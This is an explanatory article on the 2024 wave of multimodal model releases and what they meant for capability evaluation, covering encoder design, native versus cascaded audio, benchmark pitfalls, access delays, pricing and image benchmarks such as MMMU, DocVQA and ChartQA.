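# The multimodal model releases of 2024 and what they meant for capability evaluation

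## What is a multimodal model, and how were models tested before 2024?

A multimodal model is a language model that takes in or produces at least one kind of data besides text. Researchers call these kinds of data modalities, and the usual four are text, image, audio and video. A chatbot that can answer questions about a photograph is multimodal, and so is one that a person can talk to, if the model itself processes the audio. At the end of 2023, only a couple of large vendors offered a multimodal model. A year later, the software developer Willison (2024) wrote in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* that almost every significant vendor had released one.

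Capability evaluation, or measuring what a model can do, originally developed around text. Many of the later problems in evaluating models on pictures and sound come from how these enter the model.

### How a picture enters a language model

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text of about four characters each, according to Google's developer guide *Understand and count tokens*. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses all the vectors so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The vectors don't have to come from words. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) explains that a language model therefore needs only two more parts to accept images: an encoder that turns the image into vectors, and a connection that lets the language model use them.

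*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the common type of image encoder, which cuts an image into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side. An image of height H and width W yields N = HW/P² patches of side P, so a 224 by 224 pixel image yields 14 × 14 = 196. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, since every pixel has three colour values. The encoder multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix to get one vector per patch, then adds a second vector that marks the patch's position. The following layers update each patch vector with information from all the others. The computation in those layers grows with the square of the number of vectors, which is why the encoder uses patches instead of individual pixels. The 196 patches make about 38,000 pairs, while the image's 50,176 pixels would make about 2.5 billion.

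The vectors that leave the encoder do not yet fit the language model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, showed how little it takes to make them fit. Their model, LLaVA, multiplies the encoder's output by one more matrix, and the result has the same length as the vectors for words. They first left both the encoder and the language model untouched and trained only this matrix, on 595,000 images with captions. Then they trained the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 questions, instructions and answers about images. (Oddly enough, a text-only GPT-4 wrote that second set. It worked from captions and lists of object positions and never received a picture.)

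*Pixtral 12B* (2024), the report on a model from the French company Mistral, describes the same design, but with a small two-layer network in place of the matrix. Pixtral's language model treats image tokens exactly like text tokens. A special marker between rows of patches lets it distinguish a wide picture from a tall one with the same number of patches. The design was still in use in 2026, when *Intern-S1-Pro*, the report on a very large scientific model, described the same sequence of patch encoder, connecting network and language model.

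Developers using this design must decide how many tokens a picture gets, and their choice matters for testing. Google counts a small image, up to 384 pixels on each side, as 258 tokens, and cuts a larger one into tiles of 768 by 768 pixels that count as 258 tokens each. Each token in a tile therefore covers roughly 48 by 48 pixels, enough for a word or two of small print. Pixtral, with its 16-pixel patches, would use 2,304 tokens for the same tile. Token counts don't strictly measure detail, since vectors differ in size from model to model, but two models can clearly receive quite different representations of the same photograph.

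A multimodal model receives video as a series of still frames. When Google tested its first Gemini models on video, it took 16 equally spaced frames from each clip, according to its report *Gemini* (2023). For a two-minute clip, that is one frame about every eight seconds, and whatever happens between frames is lost. Later models can process more frames. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes training that lets the model use 66 tokens per frame instead of 258, so about three hours of video fit in the space that one hour took before. An audio encoder turns short stretches of sound into vectors, which also join the sequence, at a rate of 32 tokens per second according to Google's guide.

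### Native audio and the cascade

A voice product can also work without an audio encoder in the language model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (September 2023) announced spoken conversations with ChatGPT. These conversations ran on a cascade, a chain of separate systems. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 answered the transcript, and a third model read the answer aloud. Willison calls the conversation "mostly an illusion", because the language model "just saw text".

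When speech is transcribed before it reaches a language model, a sincere "great, thanks" and a resentful one become the same text. Speakers from Glasgow and Houston who say the same words also produce the same transcript if the recogniser works well, so a better recogniser removes the accent more thoroughly. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) reports that GPT-4 could not observe tone, multiple speakers or background noise in this arrangement, or laugh, sing or express emotion in reply. Pauses and hesitations rarely survive transcription, and the three steps of transcribing speech, generating a reply and converting it to audio took 2.8 seconds on average with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4.

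GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, has native audio, meaning the model processes sound directly, without a separate program first turning speech into text. OpenAI trained one network on text, images and audio together, and the average response time to speech fell to 0.32 seconds. OpenAI also published a system card, which is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. In one example from the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a user asks about a speaker's accent, and the model can reply that the person sounds British. A language model at the end of a cascade receives only text, so it could only guess the accent from the choice of words.

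The two designs can share parts. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) notes that Qwen 2.5 Omni, an open model from Alibaba, uses a modified encoder from Whisper, the program that transcribed speech for ChatGPT. Whisper outputs text in the cascade, while the modified encoder in Qwen 2.5 Omni outputs vectors, which can still carry some information about the speaker's voice.

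A tester cannot always tell from the outside which design a product uses. After OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, ChatGPT offered a GPT-4o mode, but Willison pointed out that its voice feature still used the old chain of Whisper, a language model and a speech synthesiser. Anyone who used the voice feature that month to judge how well GPT-4o processed audio was therefore testing Whisper instead.

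Native audio did not solve the problem of timing either. Uberti and Malkani explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that earlier voice systems relied on a turn detector, a tiny model that guesses when the user has finished speaking. If it guesses too early, it cuts the user off, and if it guesses too late, the reply feels sluggish. GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, has no turn detector in the audio path and can listen and speak at the same time. But it passes harder questions to a separate reasoning model, as *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* describes, so a score for ChatGPT's voice mode once again depends on more than one model.

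### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. For example, a benchmark might consist of 100 photographs of wall clocks, each with a multiple-choice question about what time the clock shows. For one photograph, the options might be A) 2:20, B) 3:10, C) 4:10 and D) 10:20, where C is correct. A model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly.

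A model that picks letters at random gets about 25% on this test, which is the test's chance level. If a model can read a share k of the clocks and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 50% then gives k = 1/3, so the model reads about 33 clocks out of 100 and guesses about 17 more correctly. On 100 questions, a pure guesser will usually score between 17% and 33%, so a model that scores 30% may not be able to read clocks at all. The formula assumes blind guessing, but models often do better than that, for instance by ruling out an unlikely option. Evaluators therefore have to measure a model's image-free baseline, which is its score with the picture withheld.

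The evaluation protocol is the set of choices around a benchmark that affect the score, such as the prompt's wording, the number of solved examples in it, the number of tries, the image size and the tools. It also includes answer parsing, the way a program picks the answer out of the model's reply. If a multiple-choice prompt does not ask for a letter, a model may reply "ten past four", and a program that looks for "C" will mark this wrong. *Pixtral 12B* describes a model losing the point for writing "6.0" where the answer key has "6".

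The test protocol can change which model ranks first. Google's Gemini report compares Gemini Ultra, the largest Gemini model, with GPT-4 under two protocols on MMLU, a text benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. In the first, the prompt contains five solved examples and the model gives a single answer. GPT-4 leads by 86.4% to 83.7%. In the second, Gemini Ultra wrote 32 worked solutions to each question. If enough of them agreed, their common answer counted; otherwise, the model's most likely answer without working counted. Gemini Ultra leads by 90.0% to 87.3%. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced MMLU, puts human experts at 89.8%, so Google's statement that Gemini Ultra was the first model to reach human-expert performance on the benchmark holds only under the second protocol.

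Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A model trained on the clock photographs and their answers could produce "C" from memory. The effect on a score is hard to predict. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that 39% of the questions on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, were contaminated. Yet GPT-4 without vision did better on the clean questions (an estimated score of 167) than on the whole test (161).

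By contrast, Gemini Ultra scored 96.0% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, after Google trained it for a hundred extra steps on web text that matched the benchmark's training questions. Its official score, after Google had removed such data, was 87.8%. The gap is only a rough measure of the effect, because the first score used prompts with one solved example and the second used prompts with ten, but a hundred steps are a tiny fraction of a large model's training.

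The last of these terms is saturation. Once most models read 98 or 99 of the clocks correctly, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, and a remaining error may well be a mistake in the answer key. Google reported that most of its tests for social bias saturated quickly, with accuracies close to 99%.

### Models and tests at the end of 2023

Willison names two notable multimodal models from 2023, GPT-4 with vision and Gemini 1.0. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) recounts that OpenAI had announced GPT-4 as a multimodal model from the start. ChatGPT users did not get image input until late September 2023, and Willison dates the release of GPT-4 Vision to OpenAI's developer conference in November. An early study, *The Dawn of LMMs* (2023), reports that this version accepted text, a single image with or without text, or several images mixed with text, and always produced text. Google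 followed in December with Gemini 1.0, trained on text, images, audio and video together.

OpenAI's best-known results for GPT-4 came from exams for humans, which barely tested its vision. The American bar exam, where GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile, contains no images, so the model's score was 298 out of 400 with or without vision. Vision added two points on the LSAT and ten points out of 800 on the mathematics part of the SAT. The gain was somewhat larger on the quantitative part of the GRE, a graduate admission test, where the score rose from 157 to 163 out of 170. The GPT-4 Technical Report concludes that vision has relatively little effect on most of the exams.

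Google tested Gemini 1.0 more widely. Of the 32 benchmarks in its report, 12 use text, nine use images, six use video and five use speech, so by count Gemini 1.0 was an exception to the usual practice of testing models mostly on text. However, the speech benchmarks all measure transcription or translation, where only the words are scored, so a sarcastic "great, thanks" scores the same as a sincere one. Google had not yet tested Gemini Ultra on audio.

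Most of the image benchmarks came from older research on visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture. According to Vo, this work developed alongside image captioning, and researchers built each model for one task and trained it on fairly small datasets. The benchmarks stayed in use longer than those models, and several appear in the vendors' 2024 reports.

| Benchmark | Year | Material | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 with vision |
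|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D | 2016 | science diagrams | 79.5% | 78.2% |
| VQAv2 | 2017 | everyday photographs | 77.8% | 77.2% |
| TextVQA | 2019 | text in photographs | 82.3% | 78.0% |
| DocVQA | 2021 | scanned documents | 90.9% | 88.4% |
| ChartQA | 2022 | charts | 80.8% | 78.5% |
| InfographicVQA | 2022 | infographics | 80.3% | 75.1% |
| MathVista | 2023 | mathematics with figures | 53.0% | 49.9% |
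| MMMU | 2023 | college-level problems with images | 59.4% | 56.8% |

These figures come from Google's report, but the test protocols still differ. On ChartQA, GPT-4 had four solved examples in its prompt and Gemini Ultra had none. Both models scored above 75% on all six benchmarks from before 2023, and only the two newer benchmarks left much room for improvement.

Safety tests relied even more on text. Google's tests for dangerous capabilities, described in a post-launch version of its report, consisted of command-line hacking exercises, attempts to persuade people in conversation, questions about biological and chemical hazards, and similar tasks. Google also tested harmful requests accompanied by pictures, and at first the models could produce captions that broke its rules. Safety training on text examples was ineffective against requests that combined text with an image, so Google had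 to create separate training examples for them.

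## Which vendors released image, audio and video models in 2024?

Most multimodal models released in 2024 accept text and images and return text. Several also accept video or audio, and a few can produce speech. The table lists the main releases from 13 vendors in order of announcement. A model has open weights if anyone can download the numbers it learned in training and run it on their own computers. The last column shows when people outside the company could first use each modality, which was sometimes months after the announcement.

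| Vendor and model | Inputs besides text | Outputs | Open weights | Announced | Usable by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 1.5 Pro | images, video, audio | text | no | 15 February | images and silent video: 15 February, by sign-up; audio: 9 April |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 | images | text | no | 4 March | 4 March (smallest model later) |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-VL | images | text | yes | March | March |
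| xAI, Grok-1.5V | images | text | no | 12 April | never; a later Grok took images from 28 October |
| Reka AI, Reka Core | images, video, audio | text | no | April | April |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o | images, audio, video | text, speech, images | no | 13 May | images: 13 May; speech in ChatGPT: July to September; speech for developers: 1 October; live video in ChatGPT: 12 December |
| Microsoft, Phi-3-vision | images | text | yes | May | May |
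| Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | images | text | no | June | June |
| Alibaba, Qwen2-Audio | audio | text | yes | July | August |
| Alibaba, Qwen2-VL | images, video | text | yes | August | August to September, by model size |
| Mistral, Pixtral 12B | images | text | yes | September | September |
| Nvidia, NVLM 1.0 | images | text | yes | September | about 1 October |
| Meta, Llama 3.2 (11B and 90B) | images | text | yes | 25 September | 25 September, but not in the EU |
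| Hugging Face, SmolVLM | images | text | yes | November | November |
| Amazon, Nova Lite and Pro | images, video | text | no | December | December |
| Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash | images, audio, video | text, speech, images | no | 11 December | 11 December, as a preview; image output for selected testers only |

### How many vendors are "almost every"?

Willison wrote that almost every significant vendor had released a multimodal model, and gave examples from eight of them, but he did not define "significant". His article lists 18 organisations that, by the end of 2024, had a model ranked above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. That list can serve as a test of which vendors were significant.

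Seven of Willison's eight examples are on that list: Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral, Meta, OpenAI and Amazon. The eighth, Hugging Face, is not, and neither is Microsoft. xAI, DeepSeek, Nvidia and Reka AI bring the total to 11. Three Chinese companies that Willison does not mention in this context also had models with image input, which brings the total to 14 of 18: Zhipu AI with GLM-4V, 01 AI with Yi-VL and Tencent with a vision version of its Hunyuan model.

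| Modality | Organisations among the 18 |
|---|---|
| Image input | 14: Google, OpenAI, Alibaba, Anthropic, Meta, Reka AI, 01 AI, Amazon, DeepSeek, Nvidia, Mistral, Zhipu AI, xAI, Tencent |
| Video input | at least 5: Google, OpenAI, Alibaba, Reka AI, Amazon |
| Audio input | at least 5: Google, OpenAI, Alibaba, Reka AI, Zhipu AI |
| Speech output | at least 3: OpenAI, Google, Zhipu AI |

The four without image input are Cohere, AI21 Labs, NexusFlow and Princeton. Princeton is a university, and its entry was a retrained version of Gemma, a small open model from Google. NexusFlow also started from other companies' open text models. Of the four, only Cohere and AI21 Labs were vendors that trained their own language models, and neither offered one with image input by the end of the year. So Willison's statement holds up well for images.

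It doesn't hold for anything else. By this count, fewer than a third of the 18 can be credited with audio or video input, and Amazon had only promised a voice mode for early 2025. The speech row is the least certain, because Willison notes that Google's Gemini apps could speak much like ChatGPT, but a cascade can do that too.

### The gap between announcement and access

Anthropic's launch was the simplest. All three Claude 3 models accept images, according to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*. Customers could use the two larger models, Opus and Sonnet, on 4 March, the day of the announcement, so outsiders could start checking Anthropic's image scores that day. AIwire's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports access in 159 countries to the API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model.

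OpenAI took much longer to release GPT-4o in full. On 13 May, it demonstrated spoken conversations with the model but released only text and image input with text output. It said that in the following weeks it would give the new voice mode to some ChatGPT subscribers, and audio and video capabilities to "a small group of trusted partners" among developers.

Until then, ChatGPT's voice button started the old cascade. Willison (2024) reports in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet* that OpenAI updated its iPhone app on 16 May to show users a notice when they first tapped the button, saying that a new voice mode was still to come.

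OpenAI planned to give the voice mode to a small group in late June but postponed this by a month. VentureBeat quotes the company as saying it was still improving the model's ability to "detect and refuse certain content". A small number of subscribers received a test version in July. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls out its Advanced Voice feature to ChatGPT Plus and Team* (2024) reports that the release to all Plus and Team subscribers began on 24 September, which was 134 days after the demonstration.

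In September, testers still had no practical way to run a large audio benchmark. A benchmark may contain a thousand recordings, and an app has no way to submit them automatically. Someone would have had to play each recording to a phone and write down the answer, and the phone's microphone and the noise in the room would have affected the results.

Automatic testing became possible in October. OpenAI's *Introducing the Realtime API* (2024) announced a public beta on 1 October for live spoken conversation, limited to about 100 simultaneous sessions for the largest customers and fewer for everyone else. On 17 October, OpenAI added audio to its older Chat Completions interface, where a program sends a complete recording and gets back a complete reply as text, sound or both. The older interface responds more slowly, but it suits most audio benchmarks better because they consist of recordings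 rather than conversations.

OpenAI gave the models behind the two interfaces new names, gpt-4o-realtime-preview and gpt-4o-audio-preview. It said the Realtime API used the same version of GPT-4o as ChatGPT's voice mode. Nobody outside the company could check whether that version behaved like the one demonstrated on stage in May.

Live video came last that year, on 12 December, 213 days after the demonstration. ChatGPT subscribers began to get a mode that let them point their phone's camera at something and talk about it. According to a copy of the release note at Devicebase (2024), the mode had daily usage limits and was not available in the European Union, Switzerland, Iceland, Norway or Liechtenstein. The Realtime API did not yet accept images or video, so testers again had to work by hand on a phone. GPT-4o's image output, which OpenAI had also described in May, did not reach users until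 March 2025.

Gemini 1.5 Pro has two release dates, and Willison's review of the year uses both. He writes that Google released the model in February, and later in the review he lists it as an April release with images, audio and video. *Gemini 1.5* (Konzelmann and Gworek, 2024) announced the model on 15 February and invited developers to sign up for a private preview. That version took up to an hour of video, but Google's software split the video into frames and discarded the sound. (At one frame per second and 258 tokens per frame, an hour comes to about 929,000 tokens, close to the preview's limit of a million.) The February version could therefore only work out what a person in a clip had said by reading lips or subtitles.

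On 9 April, Google released Gemini 1.5 Pro as a public preview in more than 180 countries and added speech input (Konzelmann and Li, 2024). Video with sound worked only in AI Studio, Google's website for trying out its models, and not yet through the API. Testers could therefore ask about a clip with sound by hand, but they could not run a whole benchmark of such clips.

Willison (2024), in *Gemini 1.5 Pro public preview*, found that the 180 countries in the preview included the United States but, as far as he could tell, neither Europe nor the UK. The free allowance was 50 requests a day, so a benchmark of 1,000 questions would take 20 days. Testers who needed results sooner could pay $7 per million input tokens and $21 per million output tokens. In May, Google also promised the model to Gemini app subscribers in more than 150 countries (*Get more done with Gemini*).

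xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced Grok-1.5V on 12 April. VentureBeat reported that early testers and existing Grok users would get it soon, and quoted the company's claim that it was competitive with the leading multimodal models on documents, diagrams, charts and photographs. The public never got it. Grok learned to accept images on 28 October, more than six months later, when xAI had already moved on to Grok-2, and heise online's *Grok* notes that only paying subscribers of the social network X could use the feature. The scores that xAI published in April therefore belong to a model that the public had no chance to test.

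### Meta and the European Union

Open weights should remove most of these obstacles. A tester who has downloaded a model can run it as often as the hardware allows, and the vendor cannot change that copy. In 2024, though, access to open weights depended on where the tester lived. In July, Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Meta would withhold its upcoming multimodal Llama model, and later ones, from the European Union. Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

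The dispute was about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, not the new AI Act. Meta wanted to train on public posts by European users of Facebook and Instagram. After briefing regulators, it told users of the plan in May, and in June it was ordered to pause. Regulators then sent it dozens of questions. Meta argued that it needed European data for its products to reflect the region's terminology and culture, and that Google and OpenAI were already training on such data.

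The law alone does not explain the decision, because the UK has a nearly identical law and Meta planned to release the model there. Meta responded that EU regulators take much longer to interpret the rules than regulators elsewhere. But Meta also kept offering its text-only Llama models in the EU, under the same law and the same regulators. Withholding the multimodal models seems to have been partly a way to put pressure on the regulators.

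Meta released its multimodal models on 25 September as part of Llama 3.2. They accept only images and text, although Axios had reported in July that Meta planned models that could reason across video, audio, images and text. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* quotes the licence terms, which grant no rights to the multimodal models to individuals who live in the EU or companies based there. Hugging Face, where most people download open models, also blocked downloads from the EU.

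Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* states that companies outside the EU may offer products there that use the models, though Axios had warned that they might be unable to. The licence also exempts people who only use such a product. An independent researcher in Munich could therefore ask Llama 3.2 about a photograph through an American company's app but, unlike a colleague in London, had no licence to download the model and test it directly. The app is a poor substitute for direct testing because its own instructions and filters affect the answers. Meta kept the EU restriction in its terms for Llama 3.3 and Llama 4.

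### Why so many releases came together

The cheapest way to build a multimodal model is to start from a finished language model, and by 2024 most vendors had one. In 2023, LLaVA showed that a single matrix could connect an image encoder to a language model. Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) describes a more complex connection that leaves the language model unchanged.

In LLaVA and Pixtral, the image vectors join the sequence of text vectors. In Llama 3.2 they stay outside it. Meta added extra layers to the language model, called cross-attention layers, in which each text vector draws information from the image. Suppose t is the vector for a word in the question and v₁ to vₙ are the vectors from the image encoder. The layer multiplies t by one learned matrix to get a query q, and each vⱼ by another to get a key kⱼ. It then gives each image vector a weight

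wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d),

where d is the length of q. The weights add up to 1, and they are large where query and key point in similar directions. Finally the layer multiplies the image vectors by a third matrix, sums them using these weights and adds the result to t. When the question is which month had the best sales, the vector for "month" can in this way pick up information from the patches that hold the labels of a sales chart.

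Meta added new layers to its Llama 3.1 text models and trained those layers first on a large, noisy collection of images with accompanying text, then on a smaller, better one. During this training, it also adjusted the image encoder but froze the language model. For the final stage, it used Llama 3.1 to filter and extend the questions and answers about images.

Because Meta kept the language model frozen, it could offer the result as a drop-in replacement for Llama 3.1 with all the text abilities intact. Text benchmark scores therefore give evaluators no information about the new image abilities, since the 11B model answers a question without a picture essentially as the smaller text model inside it would.

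A vendor could build a multimodal model using an encoder or language model that another organization had developed. LLaVA combined an image encoder from OpenAI with an open language model derived from Meta's Llama. Nvidia built the 72-billion-parameter version of NVLM on Alibaba's Qwen2 and took the image encoder from InternVL, a Chinese research project. Alibaba built its audio model, Qwen2-Audio, starting from the encoder in OpenAI's Whisper.

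These shortcuts only partly explain the pattern in the counts. They make it easy to add an input, and image input spread to 14 of the 18 organisations. Speech output is harder, because the model has to produce sound as well as take it in, and few vendors offered it. But an audio encoder is about as easy to attach as an image encoder, so the technique cannot explain why far fewer vendors offered audio input. Perhaps customers had more documents and screenshots to process than recordings, or vendors expected a cascade to be enough.

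Competition probably drove the pace of these releases. By Willison's account, no organisation had a model that beat GPT-4 at the end of 2023, and a year later 18 did, so a good text model no longer set a vendor apart. OpenAI made GPT-4o free to all users in May, with image input, and Anthropic did the same with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, which made it hard for other vendors to charge for a chatbot without image input. In December, Google released a preview of live video one day before OpenAI did. This evidence is circumstantial, but the timing of the two live video releases is unlikely to be a coincidence.

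### What a picture cost

Prices fell at the same time. In December 2023, OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4. A year later, GPT-4o cost $2.50 and the smaller GPT-4o mini $0.15. Google and Anthropic bill images as ordinary input tokens, so every cut in their text prices also made image inputs cheaper.

Willison calculated that Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, Google's cheapest model, could write a short description of each of the 68,000 photographs in his personal library for $1.68. Each photograph takes about 260 input tokens, so the input would total 17.68 million tokens and cost $0.66 at $0.0375 per million. Each description takes about 100 output tokens, so the output would total 6.8 million tokens and cost $1.02 at $0.15 per million. At that rate, describing every image in a thousand-image benchmark would cost about 2.5 cents.

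Seven months before Google released that model, Anthropic had advertised that Claude 3 Haiku, the cheapest Claude 3 model, could process 2,500 images per dollar (The Decoder, 2024). At that rate, processing Willison's library would have cost $27.20. *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic* (Willison, 2024) gives Haiku's price as $0.25 per million input tokens, so a dollar bought four million input tokens, or 1,600 for each of the 2,500 images. Anthropic's figure therefore seems to cover only the image input, not the text output. If so, the fair comparison is with Google's $0.66, and Haiku would have cost about 41 times as much.

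That factor arises because Google charged about 6.7 times less per token and used about 6.2 times fewer tokens per picture. Fewer tokens can carry less detail, which hardly matters for describing a butterfly but may matter a lot for reading a receipt. Willison shows one description, of two butterflies at a feeder, and he did not intend his calculation to measure accuracy.

Price also depended on the model. Claude 3 Opus cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. At 1,600 input tokens per picture and 100 output tokens per description, describing the same library would have cost about $2,140.

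Audio remained expensive in 2024. OpenAI charged $100 per million audio input tokens for the Realtime API, twenty times its price for text input, and $200 per million for audio output. That was about 6 cents per minute of listening and 24 cents per minute of speaking. A test with a thousand 15-second spoken questions and 30-second spoken answers would have cost $15 for the questions and $120 for the answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro was cheaper for audio input, at about 1.3 cents per minute (32 tokens per second at the April price of $7 per million), but it replied only in text. A tester on a small budget could afford almost any image benchmark but had to plan for the cost of testing a model's speech.

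By late 2026, image input is standard among the leading models. For example, Roboflow's *SpaceXAI Grok Block in Workflows* offers Grok 4.5 and 4.6 for reading text in images and detecting objects, alongside models from other vendors. Speech is less established, and even GPT-Live relies on a separate model for harder questions.

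## What could be tested once models accepted images?

Once models accepted images, evaluators could ask them about circuit diagrams, X-rays and bar charts. Evaluators could also test models on using ordinary computer programs by showing them the screen. In most image benchmarks from 2024, each task was a short question about one picture. By late 2026, some benchmarks had tasks that required a finished report based on a folder of drawings and scans.

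### College problems and mathematics

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tests college-level knowledge with 11,550 problems that about 50 university students collected from textbooks, quizzes and exams in 30 subjects. The pictures include paintings, medical images, chemical structures and sheet music, and about 94% of the problems are multiple-choice.

One problem shows a diagram of a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads symbols and moves between states, drawn as circles. GPT-4 with vision detected the double circles but did not interpret them as states in which the machine accepts its input, so it got the answer wrong.

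A program scores each reply by searching it for a letter or a final number. If it finds no valid letter in the reply to a multiple-choice question, it picks an option at random. A model that refused every multiple-choice question would therefore score about as well as random guessing, which gets 22% on the 900 problems for which most vendors report scores.

On those 900 problems, Claude 3 Opus scored 59.4%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 62.2% and GPT-4o 69.1%, the highest score in the benchmark's own table by mid-2024. Yue and colleagues also tested 90 final-year students, three per subject, who could use their textbooks but not the internet. The weakest scored 76.2%, the middle group 82.6% and the best 88.6%. OpenAI reported 84.2% for GPT-5 in August 2025, slightly above the middle group.

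*MathVista* (Lu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models can solve mathematics problems that involve pictures. Most of its 6,141 questions come from 28 older datasets, and 736 are new questions about puzzle figures, function plots and figures from scientific papers. A question might show a plotted curve and ask how many times it crosses zero. Because 45% of the questions are not multiple choice, the scoring program uses GPT-4 to find the answer in a long reply. In a trial on 200 examples, GPT-4 extracted the answer correctly more than 99.5% of the time.

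People scored 60.3% on MathVista, about ten points more than GPT-4 with vision. Anthropic reported 67.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, so models passed the human score on MathVista well before they passed the middle group on MMMU. This is probably partly because the two benchmarks compared models with different groups of people. MathVista used crowd workers with at least a high school diploma, who had 20 minutes for five questions, while MMMU used students who had textbooks.

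By 2026, many of these questions had become too easy. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models, from small to flagship, on 23,250 items from 18 image benchmarks, including MMMU and MathVista. The models' average accuracy was above 90% on 49.7% of the items. They then built a smaller benchmark without the saturated items, the items that models could answer from the text alone, and 1,569 faulty ones. The new benchmark kept only 15.7% of the MMMU items.

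The faulty items matter more as models improve. On 695 items, none of the 12 models was ever marked correct, and a manual check found that 27.8% of these items, or about 193, were faulty. Some had a wrong answer in the key, for example, so a model that gave the right answer was marked wrong.

Yuan and colleagues compared 27 models. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 77.3% on the full collection and 65.2% on the filtered one. The ranking hardly changed, and the top three models stayed the same. The old benchmarks were therefore still useful for ranking models, but their scores overstated how well the models handled pictures.

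### Documents and charts

DocVQA is a set of 50,000 questions about scanned pages. Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar (2020) chose the pages from an archive of industry documents, most of them from 1960 to 2000, and paid workers to write the questions. To answer one of them, a model must find the ZIP code in a letter, which is 80202.

The main score gives partial credit for near misses because text recognition is never perfect. An answer earns 1 − d/L, where d is the smallest number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn it into the correct answer, and L is the length of the longer of the two. If d/L is one half or more, the answer earns nothing. A model that answers with the postal code 80203 when one of the five digits is wrong still earns 0.8 points, although that code belongs to a different place.

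On DocVQA, a test of questions about document images, people score 98.1 out of 100 when near-matches earn partial credit, and 94.36% when answers must match exactly. In June 2024, Anthropic reported a partial-credit score of 95.2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model was therefore still slightly behind people, although a reader who compared its score with the better-known 94.36% would think it was ahead. Its score left later models little room to improve.

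DocVQA also tests a narrow range of skills. For 87% of the test questions, the answer appears word for word in the text that text-recognition software extracts from the page, so most of the benchmark measures whether a model can find a passage and copy it.

Questions about charts often take more than one step to answer. *ChartQA* (Masry, Do and colleagues, 2022) uses charts from Statista, the Pew Research Center, Our World in Data and the OECD. One question about a line chart on Brazil's economy is what the orange line's peak is (87), and another is in which year opinions diverged most (2015). In a sample of 300 human-written questions, 76% needed at least two operations, such as a subtraction followed by a comparison.

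ChartQA accepts a number within 5% of the correct one, because bar heights are hard to read exactly. Applied literally, this rule is far too loose for years. If the correct answer is 2015, any year from 1915 to 2115 would be accepted.

In June 2024, Anthropic reported 90.8% on ChartQA for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ten points more than Gemini Ultra had scored six months earlier. Researchers were already building harder tests, such as CharXiv (2024), which uses 2,323 charts from scientific papers. These charts may have several panels and symbols that only a specialist knows. On CharXiv's reasoning questions, GPT-4o scored 47.1% and people scored 80.5%. In August 2025, OpenAI reported 81.1% for GPT-5, so models took little more than a year to reach the human score.

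*ChartQAPro* (2025) added dashboards and infographics, along with hypothetical questions, conversations about a chart and claims to check against it. Chartography, from the data company Surge AI, is closer to professional work, with graphics such as candlestick charts, contour maps and survival curves from medical trials. On its leaderboard for 2026 models, Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra 71% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.3%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored only 46.2%, so professional charts still clearly separate leading models.

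### A chart question in three steps

Suppose a bar chart shows the number of bicycles sold in five cities, in thousands. The vertical axis runs from 20 to 100, and the bars have no numbers printed on them. The task is to find the ratio of sales in Lyon to sales in Nice.

The first step is to read the axis, which covers 80 units in 320 pixels, or four pixels per unit, and starts at 20, not zero. The second step is to find the right bars and measure them. Lyon's bar is 220 pixels high, which gives 20 + 220/4 = 75, and Nice's is 40 pixels high, which gives 20 + 40/4 = 30. The third step is to divide 75 by 30, which gives 2.5. A model does not count pixels, but it has to extract the same information from the picture.

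A mistake in any of the steps produces a wrong answer:

| Step | Mistake | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the axis | assumes that the axis starts at zero | 55/10 | 5.5 |
| Finding the bars | takes a neighbouring bar of 50 for Nice | 75/50 | 1.5 |
| Computing the ratio | subtracts instead of dividing | 75 − 30 | 45 |

A model's wrong answer about a chart may come from missing background knowledge, such as the fact that designers sometimes cut off the bottom of an axis. It may also come from an error in reading the image or in reasoning. The scoring program marks all three kinds of mistake simply as wrong.

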